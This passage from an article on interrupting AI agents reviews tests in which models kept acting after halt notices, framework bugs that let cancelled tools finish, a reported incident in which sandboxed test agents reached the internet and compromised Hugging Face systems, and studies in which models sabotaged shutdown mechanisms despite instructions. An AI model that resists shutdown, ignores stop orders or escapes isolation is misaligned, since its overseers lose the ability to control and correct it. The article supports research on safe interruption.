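The failures in the conversation are more worrying than those in command output, where a model has good reason to distrust a notice because attackers can plant instructions there. The models are also old, and they had little reason to think that finishing the check would hurt anybody. Munirathinam later tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. They stopped of their own accord in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. Newer models may well be more obedient, but a developer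 would have to test that for each model.

When Zou and colleagues interrupted agents 60 percent of the way through web tasks, they also found that an agent could acknowledge a message without acting on it. In one task, the user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route.

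The interruptions did little harm. When the user added a requirement, each model failed between one and five of the 165 tasks that it had completed in the comparison run without the interruption. When the user corrected a mistake in the original request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half the tasks within about 15 further actions, whereas most models almost never succeeded without the correction. The test doesn't show what an agent would do if the user cancelled everything, because the users always wanted a result in the end.

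### Stopping the program around the model

A stop is more reliable when the program that runs the model, often called the harness, carries it out. In another part of Munirathinam's test, the harness searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the run when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs that contained a notice and none of the 60 that didn't. This result follows from the design, but it held across six different models. In the 120 runs where stopping was left to the models, they took 195 further actions after the notice.

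Ending the run this way amounts to dropping the goal. Under Munirathinam's rules for the notice, an agent may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state and should report what it has done. A harness that ends the run immediately prevents both. After ending the run, the harness could start a new one with a time limit and access only to the tools needed for cleanup.

Even the harness may not be able to stop a tool that is already running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six agent frameworks using small programs without a language model, so a better model would not have changed the results. In all five Python frameworks (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI), a tool running on a separate thread could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Tools written so that Python could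 interrupt them stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even a tool written to be interruptible kept running.

Time limits had similar problems. With LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, the action could still happen after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete, which is more accurate but means the limit didn't restrict how long the action ran. OpenAI's framework didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, so the developer would at least discover the problem before running the agent.

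Khan also found two public reports of failed cancellations. In one, part of a LangGraph program kept running after the user cancelled the program. In the other, a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. Two reports don't show how common the problem is, especially since users who believe a run has stopped may never check.

If a framework reports a cancellation too early, the cleanup may start too early and miss an action that has not yet taken effect. The harness should wait until the tool has ended or make sure that the tool can no longer act. Khan's solution is a separate program that approves each action before it takes effect and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. This prevented the failures in all six frameworks, provided that every action went through the program.

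Tools can also check for cancellation themselves. Khan found that a blocking task in Temporal, a system for running long processes, completed its action after a cancellation. The same task stopped in time if it regularly reported back to the system, because Temporal uses those reports to notify a task that it has been cancelled.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what else has to happen for a stop to be complete:

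- No tool starts and no request goes to the model after the harness has accepted the stop.
- The harness withdraws every open request for approval.
- Helper agents stop too, and report who stopped them.
- The model later receives only true information about what happened.
- The program runs its end-of-session procedures before it exits.

Tests covered the first three requirements, but the last two were still unresolved. In one failure, the program stopped correctly but then crashed while exiting and skipped its end-of-session procedures, where a developer might well have put the cleanup. In another, the harness treated a stop request as a failure because the request arrived while the program was waiting to retry. To avoid this mistake, BDI researchers distinguish aborting from failing.

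The paper recommends testing a stop at every phase of a run, including while a tool is working and while a person is considering an approval. It also recommends repeating the test thirty times in the phases most prone to timing errors. One of the paper's own stop tests failed once in ten runs and nobody found the cause, a failure that a single successful test would have missed.

Sometimes the people who could stop an agent don't know they need to. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A stop button at OpenAI would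 not have helped until somebody there realised what the agents were doing.

Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figure is approximate. Systems that are stopped before they do harm rarely get into such a database, so the figure also doesn't measure how often stop commands fail. Where a stop would have been possible, the usual obstacle for agents and physical systems was a lack of technical means, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes it was mostly a lack of clear authority to act.

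### Whether the agent has a reason to avoid interruption

An agent can fail to stop without a motive to continue, as Yue's probably did. A BDI agent that won't stop until its abort methods finish is following a cleanup rule, and it doesn't choose plans to make interruption less likely unless a designer has programmed it to.

As Perez recounts, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that a program that learns from rewards can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, and that designers can prevent this only with some learning algorithms. For example, if people keep stopping a robot in one aisle and it earns no reward while stopped, it may learn to stay out of that aisle. Russell later argued that an agent will reliably let people switch it off only if it remains uncertain about its objective. Thornley (2025) proved that agents satisfying seemingly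 modest conditions will often try to get a shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot make disobeying a shutdown order always unacceptable, so the order needs absolute priority over every other objective. Schlatter and colleagues (2025), according to Munirathinam, ran more than 100,000 trials in which a language model learned that its environment would shut down before it could finish its task. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, up to 97 percent of the time, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

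Sabotage is much stronger evidence of a motive than GPT-4o's behavior in Munirathinam's test. GPT-4o acknowledged the notice and finished its routine check, but did not tamper with the means of stopping it. Still, the models in the shutdown experiments may only have had the goal of completing their tasks, which doesn't require a goal of surviving.

Whatever the motive, an agent shouldn't be able to alter the mechanism that stops it. The BDI rules by Harland and colleagues would need a safeguard against this, because they store an abort signal among the agent's beliefs, and CAN lets any plan delete a belief. A badly written plan could accidentally cancel Alice's order to stop. The designer should allow only the part of the program that receives orders to change these signals.
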